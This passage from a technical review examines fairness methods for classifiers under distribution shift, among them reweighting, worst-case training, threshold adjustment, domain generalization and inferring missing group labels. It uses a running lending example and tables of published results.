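The comparison also does not show which steps helped. The source-only model had no fairness training, and the four rival fairness methods used no target data. One of them, exponentiated gradient reduction, already had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 and a gap of 0.06 on the first split. A fairer test would have included a model trained with steps 1 to 3 and another trained without step 4. For demographic parity, the domain alignment in step 4 may be unnecessary, since step 5 works on the target groups directly.

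### Reweighting and worst-case training

Reweighting doesn't require matching features. The lender weights each source applicant by the frequency of such applications in the target divided by their frequency in the source. Under covariate shift, the weighted source data then represents the target, including its labels, so the lender can equalize true positive rates on the weighted data.

A few applicants may get enormous weights, leaving the others with little influence. Suppose the applications differ in one feature, which is normally distributed with the same spread in both domains. If the means are one standard deviation apart, 1,000 source records are worth about 370 target records. At two standard deviations they are worth 18, and at three, less than one.

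Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) overstate the case in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* when they say that reweighting loses its error guarantee for any two such distributions with slightly different means. The condition they cite, a finite average weight in the target, holds in this example. But the average grows so quickly with the distance between the means that their practical concern is justified.

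They propose training for the worst case instead, using labelled source data and target inputs with group membership. The criterion is equal true positive rates. Since nobody knows the target labels, a hypothetical opponent chooses them:

1. The method estimates how common each kind of application is in each domain.
2. A first classifier, trained without a fairness penalty, estimates how many positives each group has in the target.
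3. The opponent assigns each target applicant a probability of repaying, so as to make the classifier's loss and fairness penalty as large as possible. Its choices must agree with the estimates from step 2 and with averages from the labelled source, such as the average of income times the label.
4. The classifier minimises this worst case. A search finds the penalty weight at which the gap in true positive rates is zero under the opponent's labels.

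Without the fairness penalty, the result is a logistic regression whose score is divided by w. If an applicant would ordinarily have an 88% chance of repaying, but such applications are ten times rarer in the source than in the target, the prediction drops to 55%. The classifier's predictions therefore move closer to 50% where source records are relatively scarce, whereas reweighting relies most heavily on those few records.

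In the example of the two intervals, where perfect representation alignment made every target prediction wrong, this classifier would instead predict 50% for every target input, because the source and target inputs do not overlap. These predictions are useless, but the lender can at least tell not to rely on them.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the fair version on COMPAS, German credit and datasets about drug use and irregular heartbeats, with three strengths of simulated shift for each. It had the smallest gap in 10 of the 12 settings, and in four of those its prediction error was no higher than any other method's. The other methods included a fair logistic regression with and without reweighting. On the drug data, its gap was large when the shift was mild, and the results depended heavily on how well the method estimated the frequencies in step 1.

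That step was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. Rezaei and colleagues shifted the data along the direction of greatest variation, then estimated frequencies from that direction and the one with the next greatest variation. A lender would not know in advance where its new applicants differ.

Worst-case training can also focus on groups instead of unknown labels. *FAST-CAD*, the 2025 work on stroke diagnosis, combines domain-adversarial training with Group-DRO, which repeatedly increases the weight of the groups with the highest loss. The aim is good performance in the worst-off group, and the closest parity criterion is accuracy parity. But the domains in *FAST-CAD* are demographic groups, as in Schumann and colleagues' experiments, so its theory covers differences between groups and not a move to a new hospital.

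### Adjusting the thresholds

If only base rates change within groups, the lender may not need to retrain. Equalized odds carries over unchanged, and *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) offers a method called TAP-GPPS for restoring demographic parity. It uses target inputs and group membership:

1. Estimate each group's base rate in the target, for instance from its approval rate and the classifier's true and false positive rates in the source.
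2. Correct each applicant's score for the new base rate.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that approval rates in the target are equal.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule to multiply each applicant's odds of repayment by the ratio of their group's new odds to its old odds. If group 1's base rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, this ratio is 7/3, and a score of 0.40 becomes 0.61.

Many pairs of thresholds give equal approval rates, and the lender uses the corrected scores to find the pair that causes the fewest errors. The lender could equalize the rates without the correction by counting approvals in each group, and the correction doesn't change the order of applicants within a group. The paper reports that TAP-GPPS reached parity on synthetic and partly synthetic data with little loss of accuracy. The method requires the lender to use group membership in every decision, and it has no safeguard if the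 applications of repayers or defaulters change too.

### Fairness between label classes

In *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), "fair" refers to "category fairness", which is similar accuracy across label classes, rather than parity across demographic groups. The paper's method, VILL, needs only unlabelled target inputs and does not use a sensitive attribute.

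These methods are motivated by large differences between classes that average accuracy hides. CDAN, a domain-adversarial method, correctly classified 68.0% of target images in the OfficeHome dataset, but only 20.3% in its five worst classes. VILL counts how often the current model predicts each class in the target and gives rarely predicted classes more weight. The relative weights are 6 for a class the model never predicts, 2.8 for one it predicts as often as the average class, and 1.2 for one it predicts three times as often as the average. VILL applies these weights to the source labels, and a second loss pushes the average target prediction towards these weights. With VILL, CDAN's accuracy on the worst five classes rose to 26.8%, while overall accuracy was almost unchanged at 67.9%.

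For a lender, the classes would be repayers and defaulters. Equal accuracy on both classes would not prevent a gap between groups, although it would give accuracy parity if equalized odds also held. VILL could even do harm in a recession, when a classifier may predict few repayers because few borrowers repay.

### Choosing a method

Schumann et al., An et al., Stan and Rostami, and Rezaei et al. did not test one another's methods and measured different gaps, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. A lender without target labels should probably choose by the kind of shift it expects. Threshold adjustment suits changes in base rates, and worst-case training suits covariate shift. Self-training has its best results on images, which are easy to alter without changing their labels. All the methods in the table start from labelled source data.

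| Method | Target data needed for training | Criterion | What it relies on | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann and colleagues | inputs, groups and a few labels | equal false positive rates | matching predictions among negatives | domains are attributes within one dataset |
| An and colleagues | inputs and groups | equalized odds | small changes that preserve group and label | used target labels to select models; no gain in parity in a second set-up |
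| Stan and Rostami | inputs and groups | demographic parity | matching features across domains and groups | accuracy often near chance; no test of separate steps |
| Rezaei and colleagues | inputs and groups | equal true positive rates | covariate shift and good frequency estimates | simulated shifts only |
| *FAST-CAD* | none from a separate domain | closest to accuracy parity | similar features across groups | theory does not cover a new population |
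| TAP-GPPS | inputs and groups | demographic parity | only base rates change within groups | synthetic and partly synthetic data |
| VILL, by Zhang and colleagues | inputs | similar accuracy across label classes | the model's own predictions in the target | no demographic groups |

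## What can be done when the target or its group labels are unseen?

A lender sometimes has to choose a classifier before anyone in the new market has applied, so it can't measure a parity gap in the target. In other cases it has the applications, and even the repayment records, but doesn't know who belongs to which group. It can then measure a gap only between groups whose membership it has guessed.

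### Several source domains and no target

Researchers call training on several source domains for use in an unseen one "domain generalization". The hope is that whatever stays constant across the sources will stay constant in the next domain too. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, were the first to bound a parity gap in this setting. They measure unfairness as the gap between groups in average score among positives, plus the same gap among negatives. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates. They prove that

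target unfairness ≤ average source unfairness + √2 × N + √2 × S.

- N is the distance from the target to the nearest source. It adds up the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two domains' inputs over the four combinations of group and label.
- S is the same sum for the features, taken for the two sources that are furthest apart.

Training can reduce the source unfairness and S, but not N, which depends on the raw inputs of the unseen domain and can be large. When the lender expanded into farming country, unfairness by this measure rose from 0 to 0.16, but √2 × N is 0.77 with the old market as the only source. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what an encoder should minimise than for predicting unfairness in the target.

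Pham and colleagues also give conditions under which a model is exactly as fair, or as accurate, in the target as in the sources. The target must be a mixture of the sources, such as a region where 30% of applicants resemble those in one existing market and 70% those in another. The encoder must also make certain feature distributions the same in every source.

| What carries over | Feature distribution that must match across sources |
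|---|---|
| Equalized odds | within each combination of group and label |
| Equal true positive rates | among each group's positives |
| Demographic parity | within each group |
| Accuracy | within each label class, with equal base rates across sources |

They work out the case of equalized odds, and the same argument applies to the other parity criteria. For equalized odds, the mixture condition is stricter than necessary. Base rates can change freely as long as the target applicants in each combination of group and label are some mixture of the corresponding source applicants.

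The lender can't check any of this before the market opens. Afterwards, it can check whether the applications look like a mixture of those it has seen, but it needs repayment records to check this within each label class. The source domains may also share a pattern that doesn't hold in the new one. *FAIRM* (2024) warns of large errors when a feature's correlation with the outcome reverses in the new domain.

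### Matching by translation

Adversaries could do the matching, but this would take one for each label and one for each combination of label and group. With two labels and two groups that makes six, and training becomes less stable as the number grows. Pham and colleagues' method, FATDM, uses image translation instead:

1. One network learns to turn an image from any source domain into an image typical of another, within the same label class. A second network does the same within each combination of label and group.
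2. The encoder learns to give an image and its translations nearly the same features. Meanwhile the classifier learns the labels, and a penalty limits unfairness in the sources.

If the translated images have the same distribution as the other domain's real images, and translating an image doesn't change its features, then the features have the same distribution in both domains. This assumes that an invertible translation exists and that the network finds it. Researchers can partly check this on the source domains by comparing translated images with real ones.

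The tests used chest X-rays from a single Boston hospital. For enlarged hearts, Pham and colleagues treated four age bands as the domains and compared women with men. For edema (excess fluid), they rotated the images to five angles from 0 to 60 degrees, treated each angle as a domain, and compared age groups. Each time, they left one domain out of training and tested on it.

They varied the weight of the fairness penalty for every method and plotted error against unfairness. The table gives the area under this curve for the misclassification rate and equalized odds, where a smaller area is better.

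| Method | Enlarged heart (age bands) | Edema (rotations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Domain adversary (DANN) | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Domain adversary within label classes (CDANN) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| G2DM, another adversarial method | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| FATDM | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Across all of Pham and colleagues' measures of error and unfairness, FATDM had the smallest area in 38 of 40 comparisons. This is encouraging because the tests went beyond what the theorem covers, since the youngest patients are hardly a mixture of the older ones. But both axes were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a hospital can't tell from the areas how large a gap its patients would face.

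The domain adversary did worse than ordinary training across age bands, where disease rates probably differ, and better across rotations, where they should not. This fits the theory, but CDANN, which matches features within label classes, followed the same pattern, so differences in disease rates can't be the whole explanation. Pham and colleagues' lower bound on the joint error from matching overall features is very weak. For the recession that cut the share of repayers from 0.6 to 0.3, their bound is 0.0006, while counting wrong decisions gives 0.3.

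Adding source domains did not always help FATDM. It did best with two rotated sources and worst with three when the number of training images was fixed. Pham and colleagues suggest that an extra source may be closer to the target but also makes the sources harder to match with one another.

### Later work on unseen domains

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Fair Domain Generalization* that equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose every repayer in group 0 scores 0.5, while half of the repayers in group 1 score 0 and half score 1. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 approves no repayers in group 0 and half of those in group 1.

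Their own bound compares whole distributions of predictions and allows any number of labels and groups. It still includes a distance between the sources and the unseen target, which they call uncontrollable. In the farming example this distance is 0.60, compared with 0.77 for Pham and colleagues' term on the same scale. The other terms depend on the information the predictions contain about group and domain, divided by the share of people in the rarest combination of group and label. With two groups and two labels, if that share is 2%, 0.005 bits of information are enough to push the bound above 1, where it is uninformative.

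Lian and colleagues train a model by minimising distance correlation, a rescaled form of the distance covariance used in FSRL. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on images and text.

Other work changes what the source domains have to provide. *Fairness-Aware Domain Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts* (2023) generates synthetic domains and trains a fair classifier on them, assuming that one transformation model can turn any domain's data into another's. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains*, point out that earlier methods are designed for a single sensitive attribute shared by all domains, whereas one market may require parity by sex and another by race. They learn one representation that matches across all domains, for accuracy, and another that matches only across domains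 with the same sensitive attributes. A single model then replaces the 2ⁿ models that n attributes would otherwise require.

On chest X-rays from several sources, *CIV-DG* (2026) reports an equalized odds gap of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for CLIP, a general image-text model, and 11.6 for its medical counterpart, MedCLIP. Neither CLIP nor MedCLIP was designed for parity. CIV-DG relies on conditional instrumental variables, a causal inference tool whose assumptions can seldom be confirmed from data alone.

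Much of the evidence in this field comes from splitting one dataset into artificial domains, as Pham and colleagues did. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *Face4FairShifts* and offer 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Existing methods, including FATDM, did worse on these images than on earlier datasets. The benchmark is a harder test, but the change from photographs to cartoons is unlike most changes a lender or hospital will face.

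### Changing the weights to imitate new data

In *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) use demographic parity as their criterion. They need only one source dataset with group labels, and no domain labels. As in Chen and colleagues' bound, the parity gap can grow only if a group's average prediction changes, so they look for a model whose average predictions change little when the data change.

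One approach is to imitate a change in the data by changing the model's weights, since the new data don't exist yet. The argument has two steps. First, any shift can be described as moving source examples to new positions, and optimal transport finds the moves with the least total distance. Second, moving the examples has the same effect on the average loss as some change in the weights. Suppose a score is 0.3 times income and an applicant has an income of 2. If the income rises to 2.2, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Raising the weight to 0.33 and leaving the income at 2 gives the same score. With many applicants, a single change in weights usually can't reproduce every new score, but it can reproduce the average loss.

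The method, robust fairness regularization (RFR), searches for the small change in weights that most increases a group's average prediction. It does this for each group and penalises the resulting increases, along with the parity gap in the source. A first-order approximation limits the computation to two forward and two backward passes per update.

RFR assumes that the real shift corresponds to a weight change within the search radius. The lender can't check this, because nobody knows in advance how large a radius would cover the shift to farming country.

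The table gives accuracy (%) and the demographic parity gap between women and men (percentage points) in the target.

| Method | Adult, mild artificial shift | Adult, strong artificial shift | Income, 2016 to 2018 | Income, Michigan to California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 82.1, gap 15.1 | 82.1, gap 15.2 | 77.8, gap 3.3 | 75.6, gap 5.2 |
| Gap penalty | 80.6, gap 3.8 | 80.6, gap 3.7 | 77.7, gap 2.1 | 75.5, gap 2.9 |
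| Adversary | 78.8, gap 0.8 | 79.0, gap 1.3 | 75.9, gap 2.4 | 73.4, gap 1.0 |
| RFR | 78.8, gap 0.4 | 80.2, gap 1.8 | 77.5, gap 1.4 | 74.6, gap 1.4 |

RFR had the smallest gap under the mild shift and over time. The adversary had a smaller gap than RFR under the strong shift and between states, but it was less accurate there. Jiang and colleagues explain that their approximation works only for mild shifts. The artificial shifts were also not very demanding, since the gap of the model without a fairness term hardly changed as they grew. An and colleagues' consistency method, which had done well on faces, left a gap of 5.1 points between Michigan and California, about the same as without fairness training.

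### Guessing the missing groups

US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex, as Liang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*, point out. They assume that the target has inputs and labels but no groups, and that a similar source does record groups. Their method, FairDA, uses two adversaries:

1. An encoder and a classifier learn to predict the group on the source.
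2. A domain adversary pushes this encoder towards features that look alike in source and target.
3. The classifier guesses the group of each person in the target.
4. A second encoder and classifier learn to predict the target labels, while a second adversary tries to read the guessed group from their features.

Here domain adaptation transfers group labels instead of class labels. Liang and colleagues assume that each group's inputs have the same distribution in both domains and that only the groups' proportions change. This is label shift with the group in place of the label. The lender can again test the assumption only partly, by checking whether the target's input distribution is a mixture of the two source groups' distributions.

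They also prove that if the second adversary can do no better than chance, the classifier satisfies demographic parity between the true groups. The result requires the guessed groups to be more accurate than random guesses and, more importantly, their errors to be unrelated to the features among people with the same true group.

### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Suppose the target has 1,000 applicants from each group, and the lender's original classifier approves 560 in group 0 and 380 in group 1, a gap of 0.18. The lender guesses the group correctly for 80% of applicants in each. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the people it assigns to group 0 are 800 real members, with an approval rate of 56%, and 200 members of group 1, with a rate of 38%. Their combined rate is 52.4%. The rate for those it assigns to group 1 is 41.6%, so the measured gap is only 0.108. In general,

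measured gap = true gap × (share of group 1 among those assigned to group 1 − share of group 1 among those assigned to group 0).

In the example, the factor is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A lender that knew this factor could divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap. But the factor depends on the groups' sizes as well as the accuracy of the guesses. If group 1 were a tenth of applicants, with the same 80% accuracy, the factor would be 0.28 and the measured gap would be 0.05.

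Errors that are related to approval do more damage. With two equal groups and 80% accuracy, the measured gap could be anything from −0.22 to 0.58:

| Whom the lender assigns to the wrong group | Approved, assigned to group 0 | Approved, assigned to group 1 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from each group, regardless of approval | 52.4% | 41.6% | 0.108 |
| 200 refused from group 0, 200 approved from group 1 | 76% | 18% | 0.58 |
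| 200 approved from group 0, 200 refused from group 1 | 36% | 58% | −0.22 |

By the same arithmetic, the true gap could be 0.40 even when the measured gap is zero. The lender could still be treating the groups very differently even if the second adversary failed completely.

Liang and colleagues argue that the errors are generally unrelated to the features because separate encoders produce the guesses and the features. This isn't convincing, since both encoders read the same application. If irregular income makes someone look like a member of group 1 and also lowers their chance of approval, the errors and the decisions are linked. The lender can't check for such a link because it doesn't have the true group labels in the target.

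The theorem doesn't cover equal opportunity, for which the errors would have to be unrelated to the features among repayers. FairDA still reduced both gaps in tests. Liang and colleagues could measure the gaps because their datasets record the true groups. Each cell gives the result of an ordinary network, then FairDA's.

| Target data, attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
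|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.677, 0.661 | 0.128, 0.050 | 0.137, 0.042 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.675, 0.611 | 0.141, 0.085 | 0.143, 0.096 |
| Adult, private sector, sex | 0.857, 0.845 | 0.100, 0.080 | 0.099, 0.073 |
| Adult, outside the US, sex | 0.839, 0.825 | 0.107, 0.085 | 0.093, 0.070 |
| Toxic comments, race | 0.761, 0.739 | 0.108, 0.085 | 0.118, 0.069 |
| Celebrity photographs, sex | 0.864, 0.863 | 0.132, 0.104 | 0.237, 0.189 |

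Outside COMPAS, FairDA removed only about a fifth of the demographic parity gap. On COMPAS, with sex as the group label, most of its benefit came from guessing the groups. The demographic parity gap was 0.128 for the ordinary network, 0.062 for FairDA without the domain adversary, and 0.050 for the full method. The adversary mattered more for true positive rates, where it cut the gap from 0.077 to 0.042. On Adult, methods that used no group labels at all sometimes did slightly better than FairDA.

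### Reweighting without guesses

In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) aim for demographic parity in scores without guessing anyone's group. They assume covariate shift and no target labels. Both of their methods start by weighting the source data to resemble the target data.

When only the source records groups, their first method, PCCS, changes these weights just enough to make the groups' weighted base rates nearly equal. For instance, if all the weights start at 1, the lender could give group 0's repayers a weight of 0.75 and group 1's repayers a weight of 1.5, then adjust the defaulters' weights so that both groups have a base rate of 0.45. A classifier trained on such data should give the groups similar average scores, but the lender can't confirm this in the target.

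When only the target data includes group labels, the second method, TFCS, computes the gap between the groups' average scores in that data and adjusts the source weights step by step to reduce it. The lender can therefore check parity directly. Only accuracy depends on the covariate shift assumption, which the lender can't check without outcome labels for the target.

Coston and colleagues tested both on US health costs, moving from low-income people to everyone else, and on mobile-phone loans, moving between two East African countries. The loan data were modelled on a real lender's. Each test had four groups, defined by sex and either race or age. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people scored above the decision threshold.

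| Method | Groups known in | Health costs: AUC | Gap | Loans: AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | neither | 0.799 | 0.302 | 0.642 | 0.081 |
| Covariate shift weights | neither | 0.786 | 0.211 | 0.639 | 0.072 |
| Fairness weights only | source | 0.799 | 0.185 | 0.640 | 0.077 |
| PCCS | source | 0.788 | 0.143 | 0.630 | 0.033 |
| TFCS | target | 0.708 | 0.034 | 0.639 | 0.044 |

PCCS roughly halved the gap in both tests with little loss of accuracy. TFCS nearly closed the gap in the health-cost test but lost much more accuracy. This loss is unsurprising because White women in that test were 35 percentage points more likely than Black men to have high costs. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the error rates of these two groups must therefore add up to at least 0.32 when the gap is as small as TFCS made it.

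*Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) later found that combining such weights with features related to the missing attribute worked little better than dropping those features.

If the law allows it, a lender would probably learn more by asking a sample of target applicants for their group, in a voluntary survey kept separate from its lending decisions. With 500 people from each group, its estimate of the approval gap would have a standard error of about 0.03. The lender could also use the sample to check whether its guesses about group are wrong more often for people it approves. The main risk is that the people who answer differ from those who don't.

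## Does a parity constraint lower or raise accuracy under shift?

A parity constraint can never improve the best accuracy available on the source, because it only excludes classifiers. But a lender, for example, cares about accuracy in the target. If the source records misrepresent one group, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors may do badly in the target, and a parity constraint that excludes it could raise accuracy there.

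### A group with missing repayments

Suppose the target has 800 applicants from group 0 and 400 from group 1, and half of each group have strong files. In both groups, 75% of applicants with strong files and 25% of those with weak files repay. The most accurate rule approves only the applicants with strong files and is wrong 25% of the time.

The lender's source records describe the same kind of people, but 80% of group 1's repaid loans are missing, perhaps because one branch threw away files once loans were repaid.

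| | Repaid, target | Defaulted, target | Repaid, records | Defaulted, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, strong files | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Group 0, weak files | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Group 1, strong files | 150 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Group 1, weak files | 50 | 150 | 10 | 150 |

In the records, most people in group 1 defaulted, even among those with strong files, so an unconstrained classifier refuses the whole group. If the lender requires equal true positive rates, it can refuse all of group 1 only by refusing all of group 0 too, which causes many more recorded errors. Approving the strong files in both groups gives each group a true positive rate of 0.75. This is true even in the records, because the branch lost the same share of repayers with strong files as with weak ones.

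| Constraint | Resulting rule | Error in records | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | approve strong files in group 0 only | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | approve strong files in both groups | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Demographic parity | the same, plus a quarter of group 1's weak files | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Requiring equal true positive rates lowers accuracy by 1.9 points in the records and raises it by 8.3 points in the target. Demographic parity does less well because only a third of group 1's records are strong files, so the lender has to approve some weak ones to match group 0's approval rate of 50%. It still does better than no constraint, but it doesn't produce parity in the target, where the lender would approve 62.5% of group 1.

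If the records are instead complete and the target matches them, refusing group 1 is the most accurate rule, and requiring equal true positive rates raises the target error from 23.1% to 25.0%. The lender can't tell from the records which case it faces, because they are identical in both. It could find out by lending to 50 people in group 1 with strong files and recording every outcome. About 75% would repay in the first case and 37.5% in the second, with a standard error of only 6 or 7 points.

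### Which constraint repairs which error

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the best rule approves the same share of each group, and that each person's label contradicts the rule with the same probability η (25% in the example). The groups then have equal base rates. They also assume unlimited data and a classifier that can use a different rule for each group. If group 1 makes up a share r of the population and each of its positives stays in the data with probability β, equal true positive rates recover the best rule when

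(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0.

The first term is the net gain in correct decisions from approving group 0's strong files instead of refusing them, and the second is the same gain for group 1's recorded files. Their sum is 0.30 in the example. It is positive for every β if η is below a third and group 1 is less than half of the population.

If group 1 is a large majority, the constraint can raise target error. When group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, the sum is −0.04, and the constrained classifier with the fewest recorded errors refuses everybody. Its target error is 50%, compared with 47.5% for the unconstrained classifier, which approves group 0's strong files.

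Blum and Stangl also consider mislabelling. Suppose the records include everyone, but they list 40% of group 1's repayers as defaulters. The best rule still has a true positive rate of 0.75 in both groups. But its recorded false positive rate is 0.39 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 0, so equalized odds excludes it.

| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | recovers the best rule | recovers it | recovers it |
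| Equalized odds | recovers it | fails | fails |
| Demographic parity | fails | recovers it | fails |
| Giving group 1's positives more weight | recovers it | recovers it | can fail |

The constraints in the table also require conditions like the inequality above. Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity fails under mislabelling too, but their model implies that it doesn't. Mislabelling doesn't change anyone's file or group, so the best rule still approves the same share of each group in the records.

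Reweighting, the last method, makes the share of positives in group 1 match that in group 0. It can fail if two biases cancel. Suppose group 1 has 200 positives and 600 negatives, and the records omit 400 of the negatives and mislabel 100 of the positives. The recorded share of positives is 100 in 400, the same as the true share, so reweighting changes nothing and half of the true positives keep the wrong label.

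The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of equal base rates. If only 20% of group 1 had strong files, the best rule would have a true positive rate of 0.43 in that group and 0.75 in group 0, so the constraint would exclude it even if the records were perfect. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the theorem to any data distribution and any class of classifiers, but still assumes the most accurate classifier is fair.

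### When the mix of groups changes

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, first consider a target where only the groups' shares differ from the source. Their criterion is equal average loss, which is accuracy parity when the loss counts errors. Suppose an unconstrained classifier has an error rate of 0.10 in the majority and 0.30 in the minority, and a classifier with accuracy parity has 0.18 in both. In a source that is 90% majority, parity raises the overall error from 0.12 to 0.18. In a target with equal groups, it lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.18. The break-even share of the majority is

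(minority error − error under parity) / (minority error − majority error),

where the minority and majority errors are those of the unconstrained classifier. Here it is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, so parity improves accuracy only if the majority makes up less than 60% of the target. If parity makes even the minority's error worse, it reduces accuracy for every mix.

They prove a stronger result for equalized odds. Suppose the source and target have the same overall share of positives and the same distribution of inputs within each combination of group and label. Then, as in Makar and D'Amour's X-ray setting, any classifier that satisfies equalized odds has the same error in both domains. If the target's most accurate classifier satisfies equalized odds, constrained training on the source will find it, however skewed the source's groups are.

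If the share of positives changes as well, the constraint's effect on accuracy depends on the size of the change. In the example with missing repayments, positives made up 42% of the records and 50% of the target, and training with the constraint still produced the best rule. When group 1 made up 90% of applicants, the share of positives in the records fell to 22%, and the constraint reduced accuracy. Maity and colleagues similarly warn that parity can reduce accuracy even if the target's best classifier is fair.

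The experiments tested equalized odds on COMPAS and Adult, with four groups defined by sex and race. The target data had equal numbers from each group and the same share of positives as the source data. The table shows average accuracy (%) over 100 runs.

| Data | Tested on | No constraint | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | source mix | 66.8 | 66.0 |
| COMPAS | equal groups | 63.4 | 65.2 |
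| Adult | source mix | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| Adult | equal groups | 84.8 | 85.2 |

The effect changes sign as the theory predicts, but it is under half a point on Adult. The test favours the theory because it keeps the share of positives fixed. It also gives the unconstrained classifier no information about the target's mix, even though simple reweighting could use that information.

### Correcting the group proportions first

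Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that comparisons with an uncorrected baseline mismeasure how a fairness constraint affects accuracy. If a group is 10% of the source and 50% of the target, ordinary training minimises an average error weighted by the wrong proportions. A parity constraint may give that group more influence and so appear to improve accuracy, even though correcting the proportions would have worked at least as well. They think the constrained model should be compared with one trained using the right proportions.

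Their estimator minimises

(1 − λ) × average loss in group 0 + λ × average loss in group 1.

Setting λ to group 1's share of the source gives ordinary training, and setting it to the target share corrects the proportions fully. Full correction makes the model depend heavily on a few people. With n₀ and n₁ people in the two groups, Asiaee and Aryan bound the excess error in the target by

C₁(λ − target share)² + C₂[λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀].

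The first term is the cost of using the wrong mix, and C₁ is zero if both groups have the same best predictor. The second term is the cost of limited data. The bound is lowest at

λ = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × source share,

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the samples grow. In practice, the lender can choose γ by cross-validation. With source and target shares of 10% and 50%, a γ of 0.5 gives λ = 0.3. Each person in group 1 then counts 3.9 times as much as a person in group 0, compared with 9 times under full correction.

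In a simulation with those shares, partial correction (λ = 0.3) gave a log loss of 0.542, compared with 0.551 for ordinary training and 0.556 for full correction. On Adult, with 500 training examples, only about five of them women, accuracy was 82.3% with partial correction, 82.1% with none and 81.3% with full correction. Partial correction mainly avoided the damage that full correction can do when data are scarce.

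The main demonstration used a training set of 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, 5% of them women, and a target that was half women. Accuracy was 74.8% with ordinary training, 76.2% with a demographic parity penalty, and 77.5% with partial correction and no penalty. The penalty thus seemed to add 1.4 points over ordinary training, but its accuracy was 1.3 points lower than that of partial correction without it. These figures are hard to trust, because predicting a low income for everyone would score about 79% on that target if Adult's usual base rates held. Ordinary training also reached 82.3% in another test with the same number of people and even fewer women.

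The same problem affects their 4.6-point estimate of the "true price" of demographic parity on Adult. The fair model's accuracy was 78.5%, no better than predicting a low income for everyone. The penalty had reduced the parity gap to zero, whereas Zhao and Gordon's adversary removed most of the gap on Adult while lowering accuracy by less than one point.

The argument is sound when only group proportions change, but it doesn't apply to the lender's missing repayments, because refusing everyone in group 1 still produces the fewest recorded errors in that group, however much weight the group as a whole receives. It is also unclear how much of Maity and colleagues' gain would remain over a reweighted baseline, because Asiaee and Aryan tested only demographic parity. Repeating the COMPAS test with that baseline would measure the remaining gain.

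### Correcting the link between group and label

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, correct the correlation between group and label in the training data before imposing parity. If the groups' sizes and the overall base rate are fixed, this correlation is proportional to the difference in the groups' base rates. Demographic parity reduces accuracy less when base rates are closer. If the difference is smaller in the target than in the source, a lender that trains on source data without this correction loses more accuracy than necessary, and its model may still violate parity in the target.

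Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the target's difference in base rates from a small sample of labels and group membership. No inputs are needed.
2. Find the shares of the four combinations of group and label that have this difference and are closest to the source's shares.
3. Resample the source to match those shares, then train with any parity method.

If the lender's base rates are 0.6 and 0.3 and the target's base rates differ by 0.15, the resampled base rates are 0.525 and 0.375, assuming the groups are equal in size and their sizes stay fixed. By a conservative formula, 876 people per group are needed to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

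The table shows results on Adult for demographic parity between women and men, where the correlation in the target is about half that in the source. Unfairness is the largest difference between one group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. FairBatch adjusts how often each group appears in training batches.

| Parity method | Accuracy (%), original source | Unfairness | Accuracy (%), resampled source | Unfairness |
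|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 80.5 | 0.021 | 82.0 | 0.005 |
| Adversary | 77.7 | 0.007 | 80.3 | 0.007 |
| FairBatch | 82.5 | 0.017 | 82.4 | 0.008 |

FairBatch does not appear to lower accuracy compared with an ordinary logistic regression trained on the original source, which had an accuracy of 82.4% and an unfairness of 0.074. By Asiaee and Aryan's standard, though, the comparison should be with an ordinary model trained on the resampled data, and the paper's table does not include one.

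On COMPAS, resampling reduced unfairness in five of six comparisons. The exception was an adversary trained for both demographic parity and equalized odds. The method can still help when step 1 is somewhat inaccurate. In a simulation where the target's true correlation was 60% of the source's, Roh and colleagues tried assumed values from 10% to 70%. Accuracy improved at every value, but fairness improved only above 30%. These targets were made by resampling the same four combinations that the method adjusts, which is the easiest kind of shift for it.

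### The case against fair representations

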